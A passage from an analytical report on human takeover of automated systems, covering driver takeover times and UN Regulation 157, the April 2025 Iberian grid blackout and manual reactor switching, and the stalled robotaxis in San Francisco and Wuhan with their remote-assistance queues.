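Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combines these effects by multiplying the takeover time by a number for each factor. The model predicts 2.15 seconds for an urgent, audible request to a driver who is doing a visual task with their hands free. A handheld device multiplies this by about 1.26, and having to account for other traffic multiplies it by about 1.20. With both, the prediction is 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20, or about 3.25 seconds.

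These figures are all averages, but the slowest drivers matter more for safety. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds describes the spread between the averages of different experiments, so it is a poor guide to how much individual drivers vary. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found individual times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in their simulator, according to The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*. Their handovers were not emergencies, so the longest times don't show how long people would take in one. But if a car allowed every driver 2.7 seconds, many would still need longer. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set a safe time budget. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded.

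### Taking the wheel and understanding the road

In these experiments, drivers typically look up within about a second of the request to take over and have their hands on the wheel within two. Understanding the scene takes longer and is harder to measure. A driver who glances at the mirror may see a car without working out how fast it is approaching.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this problem before automated cars existed, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends or makes choices. The researchers varied how much the program decided, then made it fail. People who had left the decisions to the program took longer to decide for themselves afterwards. They still knew the basic facts of the situation but understood less well what those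 facts meant. Both effects were smaller in people who had kept a share of the decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from working things out to passively watching.

If that is right, a louder alarm will get a driver's hands to the wheel sooner without much improving their understanding of the situation. It would also help explain why the drivers taking over from automation in the BMW simulator handled the car so roughly even with time to spare, because they had to work out in a few seconds what the manual drivers had been following all along.

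Long-term skill loss also affects handling and understanding differently. Bainbridge expected operators who only monitor a process to lose their manual skills. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) by having 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

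The sample was only sixteen pilots, and unlike most drivers, airline pilots train and take tests throughout their careers. The result still narrows Bainbridge's claim, because practice at steering by hand would not be enough to restore what these pilots had lost. They would also need to practice following the flight in their heads, which they can do while the autopilot is on.

### What a simulator cannot show

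Volunteers in a simulator know that something is likely to happen. Gold and colleagues introduced their drivers to the takeover request in a practice drive. In 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, the same people drove in more than one condition, and people take over about a second faster the second time. Someone who has commuted for a year without a takeover request would have neither the practice nor the expectation.

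The sessions are also short. The BMW drivers were asked to take over after about 15 minutes, within the half hour that Bainbridge thought people could keep watching effectively. Zhang and colleagues could not estimate the effect of longer periods, because many studies did not record how long the car had been driving itself or how drowsy the driver was. Both probably matter. A sleeping driver is the kind of extreme case that causes crashes, and a few minutes of a tablet game will not put a driver to sleep.

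However, volunteers may feel less need to hurry in a simulator than on a road because they are in no danger. It is therefore unclear whether the measured times are too short or too long overall. Zhang and colleagues think the direction of the effects may carry over to real traffic even if the exact times do not. Simulator realism made no significant difference in their model, which is mildly reassuring, but only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

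### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules on these questions for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane without continuous input from the driver. The systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The original regulation, in force since January 2021, limited them to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted an amendment in June 2022 raising the limit to 130 km/h.

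When the system needs the driver to take back control, it issues a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a takeover request, and must keep driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't respond, the system performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings the car to a stop. In normal operation, it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre.

A car at 130 km/h covers 36.1 metres per second. If it keeps that speed until the manoeuvre begins and then brakes at 4 m/s², the most that the regulation normally intends, it travels more than half a kilometre:

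| Point after the demand | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover in the 129 studies | 2.72 s | 98 m |
| Latest point for a stronger warning | 4 s | 144 m |
| Longer budget in the BMW experiment | 7 s | 253 m |
| Earliest normal start of the manoeuvre | 10 s | 361 m |
| Standstill | 19 s | 524 m |

Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time and is adequate according to one earlier review cited by Zhang and colleagues. According to another, less than seven seconds is too little for a fully distracted driver. The bigger difference from the BMW experiment is that the car must be able to act if the driver fails to. The United Nations rules require it to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, and to make an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent, so it would have to handle the crash that Gold and colleagues placed in front of their drivers.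 Stopping on a motorway can be dangerous too, so systems that drive faster than 60 km/h must also be able to change lanes to reach a safer place, such as the hard shoulder.

The rules also require the system to check whether the driver is available, using at least two signs, such as blinking or head movement, over up to 30 seconds. If it cannot confirm them, it warns the driver for up to 15 seconds and then issues a transition demand. With the ten seconds that follow the demand, the car could travel for 55 seconds after the driver falls asleep, or about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h, before it begins to stop. This delay is tolerable only because the car keeps driving competently. When the system issues a demand, it must also switch off films and other activities on the car's built-in displays, but it cannot stop the driver from using a handheld phone, which caused one of the longest delays in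 the studies.

During a transition demand, the system may switch off when the driver takes hold of the wheel only if it also detects from the direction of their eyes or head that they are attentive. This is a sensible check against a sleepy grab at the wheel, but the BMW drivers were looking at the road too, and many still did not know what was beside them. The driver can also override the system by steering or braking firmly enough, although the car may reduce or block an input that is predicted to cause an imminent collision. This is an exception to the statement in the regulation's introduction that the driver can override the system at any time. It protects people from a panicked swerve, but it lets the car's assessment overrule the driver's.

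The driver has the weakest protection during a severe failure of the car or the system, such as a loss of power. The minimum risk manoeuvre may then begin at once, and the system may be unable to meet the other requirements. It only has to "aim at" returning control safely to the driver. Someone who was reading a moment earlier may therefore have much less than ten seconds to take over, when the car is hardest to drive.

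In June 2026 the same UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems and said it expects them to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A longer warning doesn't help when there is no driver aboard, so the car has to stop safely by itself or get help from someone at a distance.

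## The Iberian blackout of April 2025: a collapse faster than its operators

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity supply. The voltage on the Spanish grid had risen so fast that automatic equipment disconnected power plants to protect them, which raised the voltage further and disconnected more plants. Within 22 seconds of the first large loss of generation, the two countries' grids began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe's. Spanish operators had equipment in reserve that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to connect it by hand. The automatic systems could act in time, but several of them made the collapse worse.

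A panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, the companies that run high-voltage grids. Spain's operator is Red Eléctrica. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the event as the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first to result from excessive voltage.

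### Voltage, reactive power and shunt reactors

Voltage is the electrical push that drives current through a wire. Spain's main transmission lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV), or 400,000 volts. Much higher voltages can damage equipment, so power plants have systems that protect against overvoltage.

Operators control voltage mainly through reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing any useful work, and engineers call this flow reactive power. Equipment that produces it raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A transmission line does both, as the power engineer Janusz Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains. The line produces an amount that depends on its voltage and hardly changes, and it absorbs an amount that grows with the square of its current:

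**net reactive power produced = (a × voltage²) − (b × current²)**

Here a and b are constants for a given line. If the current halves, the line absorbs a quarter as much reactive power, so the voltage rises. A grid with lightly loaded lines therefore tends to have high voltage.

Conventional power stations can correct this continuously, because their generators have regulators that make them absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises. A shunt reactor is a cruder device, a large coil (unrelated to a nuclear reactor) that absorbs a block of reactive power when someone connects it to the grid.

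Wind and solar plants feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current. Inverters can also regulate voltage, and Portugal requires them to help do so. Spain instead required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they generated. A solar plant that halved its output also halved its absorption, even if the voltage was already too high.

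### The half hour before the collapse

Wind and solar plants supplied about 70 per cent of Spain's generation that day, much of it from the south-west. By Bialek's count, only ten conventional plants were regulating the voltage, fewer than usual and mostly in the centre and north. Reactive power works locally, so these plants could do little to control voltage in the south. A generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the previous evening. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) records that another unit replaced it overnight, but that Red Eléctrica decided in the morning that it didn't need one for the rest of the day.

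At 12:03, power and voltage on the Iberian grid began to oscillate about once every 1.6 seconds, and this lasted five minutes. The panel traced the oscillation to inverter-type equipment in one area of southern Spain, and Bialek blames faulty controls at a single solar plant. From 12:19 to 12:22, Spain and Portugal moved against eastern Europe in a slower oscillation of about five seconds per swing, a pattern grid engineers already knew well.

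The oscillations died away after Spanish and French operators followed their joint procedure for damping them. The operators reconnected lines inside Spain, reduced the flow to France and set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry a fixed amount of power.

The same measures also raised the voltage. With more lines in service and lower exports, each line carried less current and so absorbed less reactive power. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage dropped too low during the oscillations. Connecting reactors helped steady the voltage until 12:32, but by then operators had not reconnected all the ones they had switched off.

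The operators' override had therefore worked as intended, and by 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kV, well inside Spain's limit. Each step was a reasonable response to the oscillations, but the steps combined badly. Bialek counts this overlooked interaction between oscillations and voltage as a direct cause of the blackout.

### The cascade, second by second

From 12:32:00, the voltage rose at many points on the grid. Over the next 48 seconds, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) and so absorbed less reactive power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the final report, adds that another 208 MW of small wind and solar generation ramped down or disconnected for unknown reasons, and that the net demand of local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems switched off.

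The large losses followed:

| Time | Event | Seconds since the previous step | Seconds since 12:32:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise | – | 0 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation | 57 | 57 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW | 19 | 76 |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces start to disconnect, 928 MW | 1 | 77 |
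| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism, and load shedding starts | 2 | 79 |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | 2 | 81 |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops | 3 | 84 |

The three large losses, the 208 MW and the 317 MW add up to 2,535 MW. The true total may be higher, because the fall in frequency implied that the third loss was more than 1,100 MW.

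Each disconnection raised the voltage because the plant stopped absorbing reactive power and the lines that had carried its output absorbed less. At the same time, Spain was running short of generation. Generators across continental Europe normally turn in step, but the shortage slowed those in Spain and Portugal until they fell behind the rest (the loss of synchronism in the table). Protection systems then disconnected the lines to France, which probably prevented a much larger disturbance in other countries.

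Voltage in Spain exceeded 1.1 times its nominal value for only 16 seconds, according to the panel's final report, as reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents counts an overvoltage only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, so the rise that blacked out Spain and Portugal was too short to qualify as a voltage violation.

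### Why the operators could not catch up

At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service. Operators switched the reactors by hand, and the panel concluded that they could not have connected the rest in time.

The operators had 57 seconds between 12:32:00 and the first large loss. In that time they had to notice the voltage rise, judge that it would continue, choose which reactors to connect and then switch them. Because the voltage had been too low only minutes earlier, connecting every reactor at the first sign of a rise would also have been risky. The next loss came 19 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected, and another followed one second later.

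According to pv magazine, the operators also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid required and what generators were supplying. Several large conventional generators met their required value less than 75 per cent of the time, and Spanish rules imposed no financial penalty for falling short.

A better display would have helped most earlier in the day. How much time the operators had depended on the action. Their other option was to have more conventional plants running in the south. It was too late for that at 12:32, but the voltage had been varying noticeably since 10:30, and Red Eléctrica made its decision about the Andalusian unit that morning.

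The warning period may have been longer still. Catalan News' *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout* (2026) describes calls between Red Eléctrica and power companies in which technicians discussed irregularities as early as January. Red Eléctrica says that people are misreading the recordings, according to InSpain.news' *Spain blackout audios raise fresh questions over what was known*. A voltage problem in January does not show that anyone could have foreseen this cascade, but it suggests that operators may have had chances to act before the final minute, when they could do almost nothing.

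### Automatic systems that made it worse

When overvoltage protection disconnected the Granada transformer, the voltage on its transmission side was 417.9 kV, below even the 420 kV limit that most of Europe uses. Near Badajoz, the last control-room reading before the plants disconnected was 434.0 kV. Spain allowed its grid to reach 435 kV. (These readings are periodic, so the voltage may have been higher at the instant of disconnection.)

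The panel found that many plants had protection settings that differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid. Some had limits below the required voltage, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) also reports that some protection measured the voltage away from the point where the plant joined the grid. This is a weakness because the voltage inside a plant's own network can be higher than on the transmission line outside.

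Even correct settings would have left little margin. Spanish rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The highest permitted grid voltage was 435 kV, so the margin before a plant could legitimately disconnect was 5 kV at most, and zero for some plants.

The grid also lost generation from rooftop solar. Neither Red Eléctrica nor the local network companies could monitor or control most systems below 1 MW. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that these systems tended to switch off when the transmission voltage rose. To an operator, this lost generation looks like an increase in electricity use. The data were too incomplete for the panel to establish the cause of every disconnection, partly because some plant owners said they had no fault records.

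The last line of defence was load shedding, which automatically cuts off some customers when generation falls short. It started at 12:33:19 and worked as intended, but it was designed for low frequency, the usual sign of lost generation, and this collapse came from high voltage. As Bialek points out, cutting off customers pushed the voltage up again, because it reduced the flow on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power. The panel's simulations also indicate that heavier rotating machinery, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid.

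The direct-current link caused a smaller problem. Operators had set it to carry a fixed amount of power to damp the oscillations, and it kept exporting electricity until 12:33:24, even though Spain was running short.

Customers' automatic protection can also make a grid harder to balance, as equipment protecting its owners' sites did in Spain. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025), from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, describes a case in Virginia on 10 July 2024. After a fault on a 230 kV line, repeated automatic attempts to restore the line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Nearby data centres switched to backup power, and the grid suddenly lost about 1,500 MW of demand. Some of their backup systems count the dips and, after three within a minute, keep the data centre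 off the grid until someone reconnects it by hand. Frequency and voltage rose, but the grid did not collapse.

### Connecting the reactors automatically

The panel recommended that grid operators connect shunt reactors automatically. Power Magazine presents this as a direct instruction to replace manual switching, while Enlit describes it more mildly, as advice to analyse the options in detail and consider a common European approach. All the panel's recommendations are voluntary.

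The stronger version has the better case, because this was the kind of fast failure that Bainbridge wanted to leave to automatic equipment. An automatic controller that detected the voltage rise at 12:32:00 and waited 20 seconds to confirm it could have started connecting reactors 37 seconds before the first large loss. If it had detected the rise only when the Granada transformer disconnected, the same delay would have meant acting one second after the Badajoz plants disconnected.

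The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, though this doesn't prove that the idle reactors would have been enough. In a report two months after the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that reactors are unsuitable for replacing the continuous control that generators should provide. A reactor does absorb a fixed block of reactive power and cannot adjust as the voltage moves, but this does less to justify switching reactors by hand. The panel also wanted generators, including wind and solar plants, to regulate voltage.

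Automating the switching also removes a check, because an operator can question a strange reading before acting on it. The 737 MAX showed the danger of an automatic system that relies on a single sensor. A false high reading could make a controller connect reactors when the real voltage is low, so the controller should compare independent measurements and do nothing if they disagree.

Engineers would have to set the delay just as carefully. Bialek notes that the transformers that adjust voltage between networks already wait before acting, to avoid unnecessary operations, and that this contributed to the slow response on 28 April. But a controller with no delay could respond to every swing of an oscillation, connecting and disconnecting reactors every few seconds. Several controllers that detect the same rise could also connect too many reactors at once and lower the voltage too far. Engineers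 would have to test the controllers together, using the low voltages of 12:19 as well as the high ones of 12:33.

A fixed rule with a voltage limit and a timer would be enough to switch the reactors automatically, without AI. The system needs protection against tampering, because an attacker who could switch the reactors could also raise the voltage deliberately. Operators must still be able to block a reactor from switching, for example while someone is repairing it. The control room should make any block obvious, because if nobody notices that automatic switching is off, the grid will again depend on manual switching, which was too slow in 2025.

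### Rebuilding the grid by hand

After the collapse, operators had hours to act instead of seconds. Restoration took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. Operators brought in power from France and Morocco and started some plants without outside supply, which engineers call a black start. They then built small independent grids around these plants and joined them.

Restoring power required manual fallback on a national scale. Several attempts to restart parts of the grid failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise those areas from neighbouring ones. Solar systems that nobody could control made the small grids unstable as they reconnected. Voice communication failed at some power plants and local network companies, although the transmission operators' own systems kept working. The panel recommended realistic black-start tests and joint training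 at least every three years, and at least 24 hours of voice communication that does not depend on public networks. The tests and training would preserve skills that grid operators may otherwise not use for decades.

### The dispute over responsibility

The panel's final presentation states that it does not "allocate or imply any liability or responsibility to any party" and leaves this to national authorities. pv magazine nevertheless read the report as dividing responsibility among Red Eléctrica, the generators and the rules they worked under.

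Red Eléctrica (2026) drew the opposite conclusion on the day the report was published, stating that it "did not fail" and that the findings showed no breach on its part. The report does contain support for the company's complaints about generators that disconnected too early or absorbed too little reactive power. But the panel declined to judge liability, so its report cannot clear Red Eléctrica. The panel also listed manual reactor switching among the causes, which concerns how the transmission grid is operated and can be too slow even when it is legal.

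*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre, rejects the claim that Spain simply had too much renewable energy. Wind and solar plants were part of the problem because the rules had them run with a fixed proportion of reactive power. Since the blackout, Red Eléctrica has begun to authorise renewable plants to regulate voltage.

Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, announced proceedings on 17 April 2026. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reports that the CNMC had found signs of non-compliance, some over long periods, and that the cases involve Red Eléctrica as well as plants linked to Endesa, Naturgy, Iberdrola and Repsol. Bialek reports that the alleged breaches are "very serious" for Red Eléctrica and "serious" for the power companies.

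Red Eléctrica (2026) replied the following month, denying any breach and asking the CNMC to close the case. It complained that the accusation was too vague to answer and forced it to prove its innocence, and it accused the regulator of a conflict of interest. Both organizations had taken part in the technical investigation. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists three members from the CNMC and one from Red Eléctrica, although experts from unaffected grid operators in Austria and Hungary led the panel.

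## Stalled robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan: too many calls for too few people

A robotaxi has no driver, so when it needs help to proceed, it can send a question to a person in a distant office. One person can cover dozens of cars if only a few need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, sent more questions than its staff could answer promptly. Some cars stood in junctions while they waited. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the internet company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. Neither Baidu nor the authorities have explained why.

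### How remote assistance works

Remote assistance is advice or permission that a person at a distant centre gives to a driverless vehicle. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies about the practice in February 2026, describes the steps:

1. The car's software meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent with the right training for it.
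3. The agent reviews the situation and replies, for example by suggesting a path around an obstacle.
4. The software compares the reply with current conditions on the road, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
5. The agent goes back to the pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

Nobody at Waymo watches the car between requests, so an agent starts each one knowing little about what led up to it, like Bainbridge's operator who comes in when an alarm sounds. The lack of monitoring also means the software has to detect its own uncertainty. If it is confidently wrong, it sends no request, and no agent knows there is anything to correct.

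Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. A US team of senior agents handles collisions and deals with the police. Waymo can manage with so few people because an exchange typically lasts seconds, and the car's software resolves most of its requests for help before an agent replies.

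The median one-way signal delay is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 25 mph travels 1.7 metres in 150 milliseconds and 2.8 metres in 250. That difference would matter to someone steering the car remotely, but it matters much less to someone responding to a request from a stopped car.

### The San Francisco blackout

The power cut began with a substation fire and affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the software sometimes sends a human agent a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the reply.

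Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, a timeline of the day. Some traffic signals were dark from noon, and for several hours the cars crossed those intersections without notable trouble. At about 3 pm Waymo began calling some cars back because its own depots had lost power. At about 5 pm requests to agents rose far above their usual level, and agents took longer than normal to reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm and hurried to park its cars or bring them in.

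Waymo therefore suspended the service nearly an hour after the surge began and almost six hours after the first signals failed. It could have reduced the number of cars on the road much earlier, while the agents were still keeping up. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* quotes him as saying that Waymo responded only after the city told it about the problems.

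The telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. One of the city's 911 dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency crews. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

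Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Most crossings therefore went well, but one stopped car can block a junction for everyone else, including an ambulance.

### What the figure of 1,500 counted

SFCTA writes that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, and KQED gives a similar number, but Waymo did not have that many cars in the city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the San Francisco fleet at about 1,000, and Fortune (2026) at 800 to 1,000.

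Waymo's filing explains the discrepancy. Between noon and 11 pm, its fleet logged 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area. The commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the area during those hours, so there were nearly two events per car. Waymo did not say how many separate cars stalled, but it cannot have been more than 829, so press reports of hundreds are plausible.

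The event count is also a poor measure of how badly the cars obstructed traffic. It includes stops in ordinary congestion, which Waymo says it cannot always separate from the rest, and it treats a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one. Waymo would not tell the city's supervisors how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic. In January it had claimed that the number of stoppages was confidential too, but it later decided to publish that number.

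More than 96 per cent of the events ended with the car driving on by itself. In the others, people had to retrieve the car, which SFCTA says happened at least 63 times. A Waymo spokesman told KQED that roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders moved two cars. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

### How long the last car waits

A simple calculation shows how a team that normally answers in seconds can fall an hour behind. If many requests arrive together and the agents work through them without a pause, the last car gets its answer after roughly:

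**waiting time = number of requests × time per request ÷ number of agents**

Suppose that 1,500 requests arrive at once, that all 70 agents are free and that each request takes three minutes. The last answer comes after 1,500 × 3 ÷ 70, or about 64 minutes. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change | Requests | Agents | Time per request | Last answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 70 | 3 min | 64 min |
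| Twice as many agents | 1,500 | 140 | 3 min | 32 min |
| Software settles half the questions itself | 750 | 70 | 3 min | 32 min |
| One request from each car in the area | 829 | 70 | 3 min | 36 min |
| Faster answers | 1,500 | 70 | 30 s | 11 min |

This is an illustration, and the real delays were probably different. The requests in San Francisco arrived over several hours, and three minutes is a pessimistic guess for an exchange that usually takes seconds. But the 70 agents also served Waymo's other cities, and a car that received permission at one dark junction might need it again at the next.

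The calculation also suggests that the agents' location mattered little that evening. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on people in the Philippines during an emergency. Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage. He was probably right about signal delay, since the extra tenth of a second is tiny compared with a stop of two minutes or more. The number of agents mattered far more, but Waymo would not say how many it had added or when its capacity would increase.

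Halving the number of requests shortens the wait as much as doubling the staff, and it costs less once engineers have changed the software. Waymo has mostly taken this approach. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dead traffic signals spike. The risk is that the software skips a check that would have caught a mistake.

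A company can also limit the number of cars on the road to what its agents can support. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says in its letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. This would have suited San Francisco because the trouble there built up over an afternoon.

The order in which agents handle requests also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suspects that companies have inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he notes that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent might have to free one car before another could move. If agents take requests in order of arrival, a car blocking an ambulance may wait behind dozens that block no one. Waymo told the hearing that it had since created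 a kind of triage for operational problems.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, called the episode an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Smith also criticises the design of the car. A level 4 vehicle, the category that robotaxi companies claim for their cars, must be able to reach a reasonably safe state without human help. Smith says a car arguably belongs at level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

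Waymo says its cars can keep driving and find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the agents. In San Francisco, many cars seem to have been still connected but got slow replies, and some stayed at the junction. An obvious remedy would be to treat a reply that takes too long like a lost connection, at least where the car can reach the kerb without crossing the junction.

### The Wuhan stoppage

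Wuhan police began receiving reports at 8.57 pm on 31 March that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). More than 100 cars had stopped. Some were on elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to *“萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放* (Gioino, 2026) in Fortune's Chinese edition.

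The police said everyone got out safely and nobody was hurt. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가* (김, 2026), a South Korean newspaper article, mentions reports of rear-end collisions.

Passengers had different experiences with the emergency button. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats one passenger's account. He saw an on-screen message to stay in the car with his seat belt on and expect staff within about five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the button, and an employee answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and let him leave through the door, which opened normally. Another passenger, quoted in 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), said the system cut off every emergency call and that it took more than 20 attempts to reach customer service by phone.

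A promise of five minutes may be realistic for one broken-down car, but not for a hundred across a city. The queue formula also applies to recovery crews, but each of their jobs includes a drive through traffic. If 25 crews each needed 30 minutes per car, clearing 100 cars would take two hours.

The only official explanation is still the police's preliminary judgement on the night, that a "system failure" was to blame. A city transport official said on 2 April that the authorities would publish their findings. According to FintecDaily, Apollo Go had still not disclosed by early September what triggered the failure or what it had changed. Some Chinese reports describe a fault in Baidu's cloud servers as if it were established. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, said in Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that a communication breakdown was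 more likely. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) thought that such a breakdown, or a software flaw, may have triggered a "safe stop" in each car.

Any of these explanations would make Wuhan a different kind of failure from San Francisco. There, Waymo's cars met the same external problem one junction at a time, and the shortage of agents turned it into a jam. In Wuhan, something the cars had in common probably stopped them together. Separate breakdowns would almost never leave 100 cars stationary on the same evening, so a recovery service planned around separate breakdowns would be far too small. More remote agents would not have helped if the cars could not receive their advice.

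### China's freeze on permits

China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles in April, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources. *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, the Straits Times article carrying the report, says the freeze prevented companies from adding robotaxis, starting new trials or expanding to new cities. Three agencies, including the industry ministry, also called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own safety arrangements. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

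Regulators finished the review in late June and began issuing permits again, city by city, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Wuhan residents saw Apollo Go cars back on the roads from early July, some with safety drivers. By August, passengers could hail them again in some outlying districts, though FintecDaily reports that users in one of these districts waited a long time without getting a car.

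The freeze limited how many cars a similar fault could stop during the review. But the authorities have lifted it without telling the public what went wrong. Unless other operators learned the cause privately, they cannot check whether their own fleets have the same weakness.

### What people beside the car can do

A passenger in a stalled robotaxi can usually get out but cannot move the car. Waymo tells riders to stay seated with their seat belts on, but they may leave if they think it best. Riders can contact support staff through the screen or the app, and staff contact them if the software detects that a trip has been interrupted.

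A police officer in Wuhan said that the doors could be opened but that some passengers hesitated to leave, Reuters reported. Getting out onto an elevated road with traffic passing on both sides may be more dangerous than staying in the car. Being able to open the doors is therefore a real override only if passengers have somewhere safe to stand.

Firefighters in San Francisco can phone Waymo and ask a remote operator to move a stalled car. Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, told the March hearing that firefighters cannot always get through, and that the operators sometimes cannot move the car. The crew then has to move it by hand. Waymo accepted at the hearing that the city relies too much on first responders to move stalled cars. A police officer's hand signals do not reliably substitute for a remote operator. Fortune describes a Waymo that drove into an active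 crime scene in Los Angeles in December 2025 and could not follow an officer's directions to leave.

These delays do not show up in crash statistics, which are the companies' main evidence that their cars are safe. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine can harm someone waiting for help several streets away without hitting anything.

### Advice or control

Waymo's vice president of operations, Ryan McNamara, told Markey that agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". Most of the other companies gave similar answers. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks do not accept remote steering, braking or acceleration from anyone, including an attacker. If no agent answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

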